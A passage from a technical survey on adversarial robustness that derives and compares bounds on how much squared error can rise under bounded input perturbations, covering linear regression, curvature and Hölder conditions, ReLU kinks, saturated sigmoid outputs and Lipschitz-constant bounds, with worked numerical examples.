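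Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, connect the two kinds of adversary by limiting the p-th root of the average of t^p, for any p from 2 upwards, with the labels fixed. Setting p = 2 gives (√R + ε‖β‖₁)². As p grows, large individual changes are restricted more tightly. When p tends to infinity, the change to each input is separately limited to ε, which gives the formula of Ribeiro and Schön. Below p = 2 the worst case is infinite. If only the plain average is limited, for instance, the adversary could move a fraction q of the inputs by ε/q each. This would add about ε²‖β‖₁²/q to the expected squared error, which grows without limit as q shrinks.

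An adversary that can share its budget across inputs can raise the expected squared error by 2ε‖β‖₁(√R − E|r|) more than one with a separate limit on each input. In the weak-features example at ε = 0.1, this is the difference between 1.17 and 1.21. The gap is larger when a few inputs account for most of the error, because the adversary can then use most of the shared budget on them.

### What happens as features are added

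If m rises from 100 to 10,000 in the weak-features example and ε stays at 0.1, R falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 while R_ε rises from 1.17 to about 100. If the adversary instead has a limit of 0.1 on Euclidean distance, the adversarial risk falls from 0.036 to about 0.012, because the Euclidean norm of the weights is 1 for every m.

The weights in this example were computed from the true distribution. Ribeiro and Schön also studied weights fitted to n training examples when there are more features than examples. Many choices of β then fit the training data perfectly, and they used the minimum-norm fit, which has the smallest Euclidean norm. Adding features creates more ways to fit the same data, so this norm can shrink. With independent features of equal variance and no noise in the labels, the minimum-norm fit is the projection of the true weights onto a random n-dimensional subspace, and its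 Euclidean norm is about √(n/m) times that of the true weights.

The ℓ1 norm does not shrink with the Euclidean norm. The projection spreads the weights over all m coordinates, and for a vector spread that evenly, the ℓ1 norm is roughly √m times the Euclidean norm. This factor of √m cancels the 1/√m decrease in the Euclidean norm. In simulations, Ribeiro and Schön found that the ℓ1 norm stayed near 0.8√n times the Euclidean norm of the true weights, however many features they added. They proved that the ℓ1 norm stays close to its average, but the formula for the average is a conjecture.

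The units of the inputs determine whether the ℓ1 norm of the weights then stays constant or grows. Dividing every feature by a number k multiplies the fitted weights by k and leaves the predictions unchanged, but a change of size ε now has k times the effect. Ribeiro and Schön considered two natural choices of k. With k = √m, the typical Euclidean length of an input stays constant as m grows, and the ℓ1 norm of the weights grows like √m. With k = √(log m), the typical size of the largest coordinate stays constant, and the ℓ1 norm of the weights grows only like √(log m), while their Euclidean norm still shrinks towards zero.

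Simulations compared k = √m with k = √(log m), using 200 training examples, ε = 0.1, and features that were noisy measurements of 20 hidden variables. Once features outnumbered examples, adding more features kept lowering both the standard risk and the adversarial risk under Euclidean attacks. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the adversarial risk grew linearly with m for k = √m and stayed almost constant for k = √(log m). Pixel values keep the same range however many pixels an image has, so k = √(log m) is closer to the usual image setting. The adversarial risk grows fastest when the attack is limited per coordinate and the input coordinates become smaller as their number rises.

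Euclidean attacks can still cause large increases in error. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) studies minimum-norm fits to noisy labels when the features have very unequal variances. It measures error against the true average of y at each input, so label noise in the test data does not count. Under conditions in which this standard risk goes to zero as the training set grows, and with enough label noise, the adversarial risk for a fixed Euclidean radius goes to infinity. The model fits the noise by using many directions in which the inputs hardly vary, which requires large weights. These weights barely affect predictions on ordinary inputs, but an adversary can exploit them. Without label noise, this does not happen, because the fitted weight vector is a projection of the true one and so cannot be longer.

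### The price of robustness in accuracy

Since R_ε depends on both the residuals and the size of the weights, one can lower it by shrinking the weights, at some cost in standard risk. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, worked out this exchange for Euclidean attacks. Their features are independent standard Gaussians, and the label is a linear function of them plus Gaussian noise. The residuals are then Gaussian too, and the adversarial risk is

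R_ε = R + 2√(2/π) ε‖β‖₂√R + ε²‖β‖₂².

For each level of standard risk R, the weights that give the lowest adversarial risk R_ε are the true weight vector multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the true weights have length 1, the noise has variance 1 and ε = 0.5. The true weights give R = 1 and R_ε ≈ 2.05. Halving them raises R to 1.25 and lowers R_ε to about 1.76, which is almost the minimum.

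With noisy labels, some shrinkage always helps against an adversary, because a small shrinkage from the true weights raises R only in proportion to its square but reduces ‖β‖₂ in direct proportion. Without label noise, R is zero at the true weights and √R rises in direct proportion to the shrinkage, so the middle term of the formula penalises even a small departure. In this case, the formula implies that the true weights minimise R_ε until ε exceeds √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict below that radius.

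*Robust Linear Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2023) extends the analysis to any norm and to Gaussian features with any covariance. The same formula holds with the dual norm of β. The best weights no longer have a simple form, but minimising the excess standard risk plus ε² times the squared dual norm gives an R_ε within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Allowing a model more excess standard risk than this minimiser has can reduce its adversarial risk by at most a constant factor.

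Under ℓ∞ attacks, accuracy and robustness can conflict severely. One setting from the literature has d independent features of variance 1/d, and the true model gives a weight of 1 to s of them and 0 to the others. With d = 10,000, s = 100, ε = 0.01 and no label noise, the true model has an expected squared error of R = 0 without an attack. Since ‖β‖₁ = 100, its error under attack is R_ε = (0.01 × 100)² = 1. This is 100 times the error of a model that always predicts 0, which is s/d = 0.01 with or without an attack. Halving the true weights still leaves R_ε at about 0.29. Here ε equals one standard deviation of a feature, so these attacks are small only compared with the largest coordinates of a typical input.

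### Training on the exact worst case

The formula also simplifies adversarial training by removing the search for the worst δ. Ribeiro and Schön note that the resulting objective is convex in β, so standard software can find its global minimum. In their simulations with k = √m, adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks and the lasso, which penalises ‖β‖₁, both stopped R_ε from growing indefinitely as the number of features increased. Ridge regression, which penalises ‖β‖₂², did not, whatever the strength of the penalty.

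When a model has more weights than training examples, adversarial training with a small radius still fits the training data perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, up to a threshold radius that they compute from the data, it selects the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm, which is the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ attacks. At a perfect fit, the adversarial risk on the training data is ε²‖β‖₁². Shrinking the weights further would reduce this term by an amount of order ε², but it would also create residuals, which would increase the middle term of the expansion by an amount of order ε. For small ε, the increase is larger than the reduction. When the radius is large enough, the best choice is to set every weight to zero.

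Xie and Huo study the opposite case, with a fixed number of features and a growing training set. For linear models, the first-order term of their small-ε expansion is ε‖β‖₁E|L′|, where L′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the linear score. For squared error, L′ is 2r, which gives the middle term of the exact formula. For the cross-entropy of a logistic classifier, L′ is the predicted probability minus the label.

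The expansion also shows which training radius ε is useful. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, adversarial training has a positive chance, even in the limit, of setting a weight to exactly zero when its true value is zero. If ε shrinks faster, the adversary has no effect on the limiting distribution of the estimates. If ε shrinks more slowly, the estimates converge to the true weights more slowly than the usual 1/√n rate.

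Adversarial training can improve accuracy on unchanged inputs. Javanmard and colleagues calculated the standard risk of adversarially trained models when the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. With fewer examples than features, training against a weak or moderate adversary lowered the standard risk because it shrank the weights, which reduced overfitting. With ten examples per feature, the benefit almost vanished, and the standard risk soon rose as the adversary became stronger. As the number of examples per feature grows without limit, adversarial training approaches the best possible tradeoffs between standard and adversarial risk.

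Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, follows the weights during training itself. The method is stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each new example, and the adversary has a Euclidean limit. For squared error and Gaussian inputs, Sabelli shows that the adversarial risk evolves, up to constant factors, as it would in ordinary least squares with a changing learning rate and a changing ridge penalty. Differentiating the Gaussian formula for R_ε shows where these come from. With c = √(2/π) and q = ‖β‖₂/√R, the gradient with respect to the weights is

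(1 + cεq)∇R + 2(ε² + cε/q)β.

The first term is the ordinary least-squares gradient multiplied by a factor that acts like a larger learning rate. The second term pulls the weights towards zero, as a ridge penalty does. Both coefficients depend on the weights only through q, the ratio of the weight vector's length to the root-mean-square error. If q converges during training, so does the penalty, and the final weights solve an ordinary ridge regression.

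Sabelli also proves that no constant learning rate guarantees that every update brings the weights closer to the minimiser of R_ε. In ordinary least squares without label noise, a small enough constant rate does guarantee this, because every example has zero residual at the solution and so no longer changes the weights. Under attack, an example with zero residual still has a worst-case error of ε²‖β‖₂². Individual examples therefore keep changing the weights even at the minimum, and the weights settle there only if the learning rate falls.

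## When the linear estimate fails: curvature, kinks and saturated outputs

A limit on the error of the first-order estimate turns the estimate into a guarantee. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define the linearisation error as

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − ∇ℓ(x)·δ|,

where ℓ(x) is the loss at x for a fixed label. In words, γ is the largest gap between the loss and its tangent plane inside the box. The tangent plane rises by at most ε‖∇ℓ‖₁, and the loss is never more than γ above the plane, so the loss rises by at most

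ε‖∇ℓ‖₁ + γ.

The loss is also never more than γ below the plane, and the sign step raises the plane by the full ε‖∇ℓ‖₁, so the worst-case rise is at least ε‖∇ℓ‖₁ − γ. Averaging over inputs and labels shows that the risk increase is within E[γ] of the first-order estimate.

The argument works for any differentiable loss, but γ depends on the loss, and Qin and colleagues measured it for cross-entropy. For squared error and a linear model, γ = ε²‖β‖₁², which is the quadratic term of the exact formula, so the upper bound is exact. For a neural network, computing γ is about as hard as finding the worst δ directly, so the bound is useful only if some property of the network limits γ.

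### Hölder-continuous gradients

The tangent plane is accurate if the gradient changes little inside the box. A gradient is Hölder-continuous, with exponent α between 0 and 1 and constant H, if

‖∇ℓ(x + δ) − ∇ℓ(x)‖₁ ≤ H‖δ‖∞^α.

The left side uses the ℓ1 norm because it is the dual norm for the ℓ∞ ball. The Hölder condition is a property of a function, not a form of Hölder's inequality, although the proof of the resulting bound uses both.

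Consider the straight line from x to x + δ. At a fraction t of the way along, the loss changes at the rate ∇ℓ(x + tδ)·δ. Integrating this rate and subtracting the tangent plane's rise gives

ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − ∇ℓ(x)·δ = ∫₀¹ (∇ℓ(x + tδ) − ∇ℓ(x))·δ dt.

By Hölder's inequality, the integrand is at most the ℓ1 change in the gradient times ‖δ‖∞, which is at most H(tε)^α ε. The integral of t^α from 0 to 1 is 1/(1 + α), so

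γ ≤ Hε^{1+α}/(1 + α).

When α = 1, the gradient is Lipschitz and the error of the first-order estimate is at most Hε²/2. Halving ε then halves the estimate but divides this error bound by four. When α = 0, we assume only that the gradient changes by at most H, and the error bound is Hε. Both the estimate and the bound are then proportional to ε, so reducing ε does not make the bound smaller relative to the estimate.

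Conversely, Berger, Absil and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Quality of First-Order Approximation of Functions with Hölder Continuous Gradient* that if the gap is at most Lε^{1+α}/(1 + α) around every point, then the gradient is Hölder-continuous with exponent α and a constant H that is at most a fixed multiple of L. So no weaker condition on the gradient can give the same guarantee everywhere.

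For α = 1 that multiple is 2, which is attainable under the ℓ∞ norm. Berger and colleagues' example is x₁² − x₂². Changing both coordinates by ε changes its gradient by 4ε in the ℓ1 norm, so H = 4 and the formula Hε²/2 gives 2ε². The actual gap is |δ₁² − δ₂²|, which never exceeds ε² because the two terms have opposite signs. The formula does not lose this factor of 2 for convex functions. The squared error of a linear model, for example, is convex with H = 2‖β‖₁², so Hε²/2 is again exactly ε²‖β‖₁².

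The constant can differ between inputs. If its average E[H] is finite, then

R_ε ≤ R + ε E‖∇ℓ‖₁ + E[H] ε^{1+α}/(1 + α).

An adversary with a shared budget can raise the error more, because it can make its largest changes where H is largest. For α = 1 and a root-mean-square budget of ε, the remainder can be as large as ε²/2 times the largest H of any input. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017) show in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* that, for a broad class of smooth losses, training against such an adversary is asymptotically equivalent to training with a gradient-norm penalty.

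### Finding the constant

If the loss has second derivatives, we can add up the absolute values of all entries of its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The largest value of this sum over the box is a valid H for α = 1. With 3,072 coordinates, the matrix has over nine million entries, and taking absolute values prevents any cancellation between them.

Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020) note in *SOAR* that even maximising the second-order Taylor expansion over the box is NP-hard, so they replace the box with the Euclidean ball of radius ε√d that contains it, where the problem is easier. If λ is the largest curvature in any direction, the second-order term is then at most dε²λ/2. This bound is exact when the loss curves along a diagonal of the box. When the loss curves along only one coordinate, the true maximum is ε²λ/2, so the bound is d times too large, which is 3,072 times for a CIFAR-10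 image.

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives curvature constants layer by layer. Suppose that a network first applies g and then f. Let L_f and L_g be the Lipschitz constants of the two functions, and K_f and K_g those of their derivatives. By the chain rule, the derivative of the combined function has a Lipschitz constant of at most

K_f L_g² + L_f K_g.

Repeating this step gives a constant for the whole network if every layer has a Lipschitz derivative. The result contains products of constants from successive layers, so overestimates in individual layers multiply.

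### Curvature from the square and from the network

For a single output, the Hessian of the squared error is

2∇f∇fᵀ + 2r∇²f.

Linearising the output keeps only the first part of the Hessian. Qin and colleagues identify this part as the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which is often used in place of the full Hessian in optimisation. They observe that it often predicts the loss better than the full Hessian over steps of useful length, although the full Hessian must be more accurate for very small steps.

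Since the square is known exactly, only the network's curvature needs a bound. Suppose that ∇f changes by at most K times the ℓ∞ distance in the ℓ1 norm. The integral argument, applied to f instead of ℓ, shows that the output differs from its linear approximation by at most Kε²/2. The worst squared error is therefore at most

(|r| + ε‖∇f‖₁ + Kε²/2)².

Taking root-mean-square averages over the distribution gives

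√R_ε ≤ √R + εG + Kε²/2,

where G is again the root-mean-square of ‖∇f‖₁. Without the last term, the inequality was valid only for linearised outputs. With it, the inequality is a true bound for any network whose gradient has a Lipschitz constant K.

For the earlier classifier with output 0.7, label 1, ‖∇f‖₁ = 5 and ε = 8/255, linearising the loss predicted an increase of 0.094, and linearising the output predicted 0.119. If the output is a sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)) of a linear score z, the true increase is 0.136. It exceeds both predictions because the sigmoid becomes steeper as the output falls from 0.7 towards 0.5. The sigmoid's second derivative is at most about 0.096 in absolute value, which gives K ≈ 55 and guarantees that the increase is no more than 0.144.

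A small γ also limits the gradient, because squared error cannot be negative. Moving against the gradient lowers the tangent plane by ε‖∇ℓ‖₁, and the loss there is at most γ above the plane. If the loss is still to be at least zero, then

ε‖∇ℓ‖₁ ≤ ℓ(x) + γ,

so the worst-case rise is at most ℓ(x) + 2γ. Qin and colleagues prove a related bound for squared error, which is sharper when the Gauss–Newton approximation is accurate. In the notation used here, it limits ε‖∇ℓ‖₁ to about 2√(ℓ(x)γ).

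This suggests that training a network for low loss and low γ should make it robust, without an explicit gradient penalty. Qin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, using two optimisation steps to find the largest gap for each image. The network kept 44.50% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 0% for a network trained with two-step adversarial training. Penalising the gradient as well improved the results on some datasets, especially ImageNet.

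### Kinks in ReLU networks

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and its slope changes only at the kinks where the linear pieces meet. Its Hessian at x therefore contains no information about how the slope will change further away.

Suppose the label is 0 and the output is 0.2 at x. The output stays at 0.2 until one coordinate has risen by 0.01, and then climbs with slope 5. At ε = 0.03 the adversary raises the output to 0.3, so the squared error rises from 0.04 to 0.09. The first-order and second-order estimates of this rise are both zero. *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) warns that the loss of a ReLU network can climb quickly after a very small step even if its gradient at x is small.

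For an input at distance c from this kink, the estimate is exact while ε is below c. Beyond that, its error grows like 2(ε − c), so inputs very close to the kink have an error of about 2ε. No constant H works for all of these inputs when α is above 0, so only the α = 0 bound applies.

Averaging over the data reduces the error from kinks. If the inputs are spread smoothly, the share of them within ε of a particular kink is roughly proportional to ε. Each of these inputs contributes an error of order ε, so the kink adds only about ε² to the average. The first-order estimate of the risk increase therefore still holds in the limit of small ε if the loss is Lipschitz and inputs almost never fall exactly on a kink. Xie and Huo assume a uniformly continuous gradient, which is sufficient for this limit but not necessary. However, a deep network has many kinks, and a change of 8/255 can cross a large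 number of them, so the limit may describe only much smaller radii.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial LassoNet*, assume a locally Lipschitz gradient to obtain a remainder of order ε². This assumption holds for two of the activation functions they name, GELU and the sigmoid. It fails for the third, ReLU, in any box that contains a kink, because the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. They argue that ReLU networks satisfy the assumption because ReLU is Lipschitz, but a Lipschitz function need not have a Lipschitz gradient.

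Smooth activation functions satisfy the assumption. Qin and colleagues used softplus, log(1 + e^x), because their method requires a smooth loss. A sharper version, log(1 + e^(bx))/b, approaches ReLU as b grows, but its largest second derivative, b/4, also grows. A smooth network can therefore still have a curvature constant too large to be useful at the radius of interest.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) compared activation functions in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They took a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, replaced its ReLUs with the smooth functions GELU or SiLU, and briefly retrained it. They then trained each version with an ℓ1 penalty on the cross-entropy gradient. Under a strong set of attacks at ε = 4/255, accuracy was 6.8% with ReLU, 30.0% with GELU and 30.6% with SiLU. The activation function mattered much less with adversarial training,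 which gave 31.6%, 32.6% and 33.4% respectively.

The kinks may have harmed the training more than they harmed the estimate. With the gradient penalty, the ReLU network's accuracy on unchanged images was only 16.9%, compared with about 60% for the smooth networks. If the penalty had only failed to account for nearby kinks, the network should have stayed accurate on unchanged images and failed under attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the penalty not being differentiable for ReLU networks, which means gradient descent on it is not guaranteed to work.

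ReLU networks can benefit from a gradient penalty in some set-ups. Finlay and Oberman trained one on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on the squared ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient. Attacks at 8/255 caused errors on 58.69% of images, compared with 98.94% for an undefended network and 46.02% for an adversarially trained one. They approximated the gradient's norm by comparing the loss at x with the loss a short step away, rather than differentiating the gradient, so their penalty is also affected by any kink between the two points.

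### Bounds from a modulus of continuity

Finlay and Oberman also give a bound that does not require second derivatives. They define a modulus of continuity

ω(ε) = the largest value of ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − ∇ℓ(x)·δ over all inputs x and all allowed δ,

and obtain

ℓ(x + δ) ≤ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ + ω(ε).

Unlike γ, ω measures only gaps where the loss lies above its tangent plane, the only gaps that matter for an upper bound. It is also a single number for all inputs, so one image with an unusually large gap can determine it. Averaging the inequality gives R_ε ≤ R + ε E‖∇ℓ‖₁ + ω(ε), where ω must be the modulus of the squared error.

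Finlay and Oberman applied the bound to a different loss, the highest output for a wrong label minus the output for the true label. This loss is negative when the classification is correct. If ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ + ω(ε) is below zero, no allowed change can make the network misclassify the image. Once ω is known, checking an image requires one network evaluation and one gradient evaluation.

Finlay and Oberman say ω can't be computed exactly except for the simplest networks. They sampled the largest gaps in batches of data and fitted an extreme-value distribution to extrapolate beyond the sample. They therefore call the resulting bounds heuristic, and they report that the bounds fail on some test images.

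Their results on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images show such failures. For the ReLU network with the gradient penalty, the bound implied that at most 55.30% of images could be misclassified at ε = 8/255, but the attacks succeeded on 58.69%. For a network adversarially trained at 2/255, the bound at that radius was 16.02%, but the attacks succeeded on 16.80%. For the undefended network, the bound was 100% at both radii, which gave no information. A valid upper bound on ω would have prevented the first two failures but would also have weakened the bounds.

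### Saturated outputs

The first-order estimate can be almost meaningless even when the classifier is smooth. Suppose the output is a sigmoid of a linear score z = x·w, the label is 1 and z = 10. The output is then 0.99995, the residual is about −4.5 × 10⁻⁵ and the squared error is 2.1 × 10⁻⁹. Let ε‖w‖₁ = 20, which for a CIFAR-10 image at the usual radius corresponds to an average absolute weight of about 0.21.

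Let p be the output. The squared error rises at the rate 2p(1 − p)² as the score falls. One factor of 1 − p is the size of the residual, and the other comes from the slope of the sigmoid, p(1 − p). Multiplying the rate at a score of 10 by a drop of 20 gives a predicted rise of 8.2 × 10⁻⁸. But when the adversary lowers the score from 10 to −10, the output falls to 0.00005 and the squared error rises to 0.9999, an increase about 12 million times the prediction.

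Smaller changes to the score show how the predictions fail:

| Change in score, ε‖w‖₁ | Linearised loss | Linearised output | Second-order expansion | True rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.25 |
| 20 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9999 |

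Adding second derivatives does not help much, because they are also nearly zero at x. Ma and colleagues make the same point about a sigmoid classifier with cross-entropy, where the gradient is proportional to the residual and the second derivative to p(1 − p). Both are close to zero when the classifier is confident and correct. A second-order expansion is exact if the Hessian is taken at the right point between x and x + δ, but the Hessian at x can be very different. With cross-entropy, the first-order estimate in this example is 0.0009 and the true rise is 10. The estimate is too small by a factor of about 11,000, a far smaller error than for squared error, because the cross-entropy slope contains only one factor of 1 − p.

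The smoothness bound still holds but is too loose to be useful. The squared error, as a function of the score, has a second derivative of at most 0.154, so γ ≤ 0.154 × 20²/2 ≈ 31, even though the squared error cannot exceed 1. The bound on γ falls below 1 only when ε‖w‖₁ is less than about 3.6.

The first-order estimate therefore makes a confident, correct classifier look safe whether or not it is. Halving the weights in the example changes the score to 5 and ε‖w‖₁ to 10. The estimate rises from 8.2 × 10⁻⁸ to 8.9 × 10⁻⁴, but the adversary needs the same ε to flip the label. Making a classifier more confident can thus lower its estimated vulnerability by a factor of about 10,000 without making any label harder to flip.

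Ma and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained networks with a penalty based on the gradient and Hessian at x. The networks became almost 100% confident, which made the penalty ineffective. To fix this, they first took a one-step attack with half the radius and computed the penalty at the resulting point. In the sigmoid example, this step lowers the score to 0, where the squared error is 0.25 and rises by 0.25 for each further unit the score falls. Extrapolating over the other half of the radius predicts a final error of 2.75, which is impossibly high but does show that the error can rise sharply. The fix only partly worked in real networks, which remained vulnerable to attacks based on other losses.

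Even for a linear model, the first-order estimate can miss vulnerability when the residual is zero. Ma and colleagues consider inputs that vary in only one of d coordinates, with labels that depend linearly on that coordinate. Gradient descent learns that coordinate's weight perfectly but leaves the other weights at their random starting values, because their coordinates are always zero in the data. The standard risk and the first-order estimate are then both zero, but an adversary can still change the unused coordinates. If d = 3,072, the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, changing only those coordinates raises the expected squared error to about 0.59.

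### Assumptions behind the estimate and its bounds

To derive the limiting distribution of adversarially trained weights, Xie and Huo also assume that the derivative of the loss with respect to the score is almost never zero. For squared error, the gradient penalty contains the absolute residual |r|, which has a kink at r = 0. The table lists the assumption about the derivative with the other conditions.

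| Assumption | What it provides | When deep classifiers violate it |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is differentiable at the input | The first-order estimate exists and is correct at that input in the limit of small ε | At the kinks of ReLU networks, although inputs rarely fall exactly on one |
| The gradient is Hölder-continuous in the box, with α > 0 | A true bound: the first-order estimate plus Hε^{1+α}/(1 + α) | Whenever the loss has a kink in the box; smooth networks satisfy it, but H may be too large to help |
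| ε is small compared with the distance over which the gradient changes | A first-order estimate close to the true rise | When the box crosses many kinks, or when the adversary can move a saturated output back to the steep part of the sigmoid |
| The residual is not zero | A first-order term that reveals the output's sensitivity, and Xie and Huo's limiting distribution | When a network fits its data perfectly, or so nearly that the residual rounds to zero |
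| The averages of ‖∇ℓ‖₁ and H are finite | Bounds for single inputs extend to the risk increase | Rarely for pixel inputs, which are bounded, if the network is smooth; possible when inputs and outputs are unbounded |

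## Bounds that hold at any radius: output variation, Lipschitz constants and certified Brier scores

If the adversary can move a classifier's output only so far, the squared error can rise only so far, however large the radius and however rough the network. Let u = f(x + δ) − f(x) be the change in output that a perturbation δ causes. The residual goes from r to r + u, and expanding the square gives an exact identity:

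‖r + u‖₂² − ‖r‖₂² = 2r·u + ‖u‖₂².

The output variation M(x) is the largest value of ‖u‖₂ over all allowed δ. By Hölder's inequality with p = q = 2, r·u is at most ‖r‖₂M(x). Averaging over the distribution then gives

R_ε − R ≤ E[2‖r‖₂M + M²].

Applying the inequality across the distribution too, as for linearised outputs, gives

√R_ε ≤ √R + √(E M²).

Neither bound contains a derivative, so both hold for networks with kinks, saturated outputs and even discontinuous outputs. For example, if R = 0.04 and no allowed change moves the output by more than 0.1, R_ε is at most (√0.04 + 0.1)² = 0.09.

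The bounds can be loose because M measures how far the output can move but not in which direction. Suppose the label is 1, the output is 0.8, and the adversary can move it anywhere between 0.75 and 0.95. Then M = 0.15 and the bound on the rise is 0.0825. But the movement of 0.15 is towards the label, so the true rise comes from moving the output to 0.75 and is only 0.25² − 0.2² = 0.0225. For a single output, knowing both ends of the range gives the exact rise, since the largest squared error always occurs at one end.

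### A bound proportional to the variation, and a wrong constant

When outputs and labels are bounded, a difference of two squares gives a simpler bound. With x′ = x + δ,

(f(x′) − y)² − (f(x) − y)² = (f(x′) − f(x))(f(x′) + f(x) − 2y).

If outputs and labels lie between 0 and 1, the second factor is at most 2 in absolute value, so R_ε − R ≤ 2E[M]. For one-hot labels the constant is 2√2, because each residual has length at most √2. Like the earlier bound with p = ∞, these bounds treat every input as if it were badly misclassified.

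*H-Consistency Guarantees for Regression* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) uses the same factorisation for predictions and labels between −B and B, but prints the second factor as f(x′) + f(x) + y and bounds it by 3B. The correct factor, f(x′) + f(x) − 2y, can reach 4B. For example, if B = 1, y = −1, f(x) = 0.9 and f(x′) = 1, the squared error rises by 0.39, from 3.61 to 4. This exceeds the bound of 0.3 obtained with 3B but is within the bound of 0.4 obtained with 4B. Three later theorems in the paper repeat 3B and need the same correction.

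The experiments do not depend on the constant, because Mao and colleagues trained with an adjustable weight on the output variation. On a wheat dataset with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01, the error under attack was 1.78 when they minimised the adversarial squared error directly and 1.62 when they minimised squared error plus the variation penalty. That difference is about the size of the reported spread. Replacing squared error with the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors, reduced the error much more clearly, to 1.01.

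### From output variation to gradients

For a single output, the gradient limits M, because on the straight line from x to x + δ the output changes at a rate of at most ε‖∇f‖₁. Let L(x) be the largest value of ‖∇f‖₁ anywhere in the box around x, and let L be its largest value over all inputs. L(x) is a local Lipschitz constant and L is the global one. Then M(x) ≤ εL(x) ≤ εL, and

√R_ε ≤ √R + ε√(E L(x)²) ≤ √R + εL.

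The formula for linearised outputs used the gradient norm at x, whereas this bound uses L(x), the largest gradient norm in the box. This change turns the approximation into a bound that holds at every radius. The bound also holds for ReLU networks, despite their kinks, because their output is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. For K outputs, L(x) is the largest operator norm of the Jacobian J from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 in the box.

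In the previous section's saturated sigmoid example, the score was 10, the label was 1, and the adversary could lower the score by 5. The first-order estimate of the rise in squared error was about 2,000 times too small. Within the box, the sigmoid is steepest at a score of 5, where its slope is 0.0066, so M ≤ 0.033 and the squared error can rise by at most 0.0011. The true rise is 0.000045, so the bound is about 25 times too large, but unlike the first-order estimate, it does not understate the rise.

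Local constants also let us apply the ceiling on squared error to each input separately. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) found less extreme results with the Brier score than with log loss because of this ceiling. Suppose |r| = 0.2 everywhere, εL(x) is 0.05 for half the inputs and 3 for the rest, and the output is a single probability. Averaging (|r| + εL(x))² gives 5.15, which is useless as a bound because squared error cannot exceed 1. Capping each input's bound at 1 before averaging gives 0.53. With only the global constant, every input would reach the cap.

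### Bounds from the gradient of the loss

Other results bound the loss directly. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, state a lemma with a worst-case part and an average-case part. In the worst-case part, a loss with Lipschitz constant C rises by at most Cε, which is exact at any radius. For the squared error of a single probability, C is at most 2L. The average-case part is the first-order estimate with a remainder:

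E[ℓ(x + δ)] ≤ E[ℓ(x)] + ε E‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ + O(ε²).

The lemma needs the remainder, since a linear model that fits its data perfectly has a first-order estimate of zero but a true rise of ε²‖β‖₁². The lemma assumes only that the loss is Lipschitz, which does not guarantee a remainder of order ε². For example, suppose the loss near zero is |x|^{3/2} and every input is 0. The gradient there is zero, but the loss rises by ε^{3/2}, which exceeds any fixed multiple of ε² once ε is small enough. A Lipschitz gradient is sufficient, as the curvature bounds showed.

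The remainder disappears if the average uses the largest gradient in each box. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, prove such a bound for the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy with two labels. (They also propose a definition of risk in which the label can change with the input.) With z as the classifier's raw score, the logistic loss rises on average by at most

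ε E[max over the box of ‖∇z‖₁],

for any ε. The proof works because the logistic loss never changes faster than the score does.

Squared error requires a different factor. If a sigmoid turns the score into a probability p for the true label, the squared error changes at the rate 2p(1 − p)² per unit of score. This rate peaks at 8/27, when p = 1/3, so R_ε − R is at most about 0.30 times the expression above. The bound holds for Lipschitz scores, including those of ReLU networks. Suggala and colleagues assume only that the score is differentiable almost everywhere, which is not quite enough, because a step function has zero gradient everywhere except at the step, but its value still jumps there.

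### Multiplying layer norms

The simplest way to bound L is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers. Each layer stretches distances by at most its own constant, so the whole network stretches them by at most the product. In the ℓ∞ norm, the constant of a weight matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. ReLU has a constant of 1.

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the output f = (h₁ − h₂)/2. The absolute weights sum to 2 for each hidden unit and to 1 for the output, so the product bound on the Lipschitz constant is 2. The true constant is 1. When both hidden units are active, for instance, f equals x₂. The product is too large because it is computed as if the adversary could raise x₁ to increase h₁ and lower x₁ to decrease h₂ at the same time.

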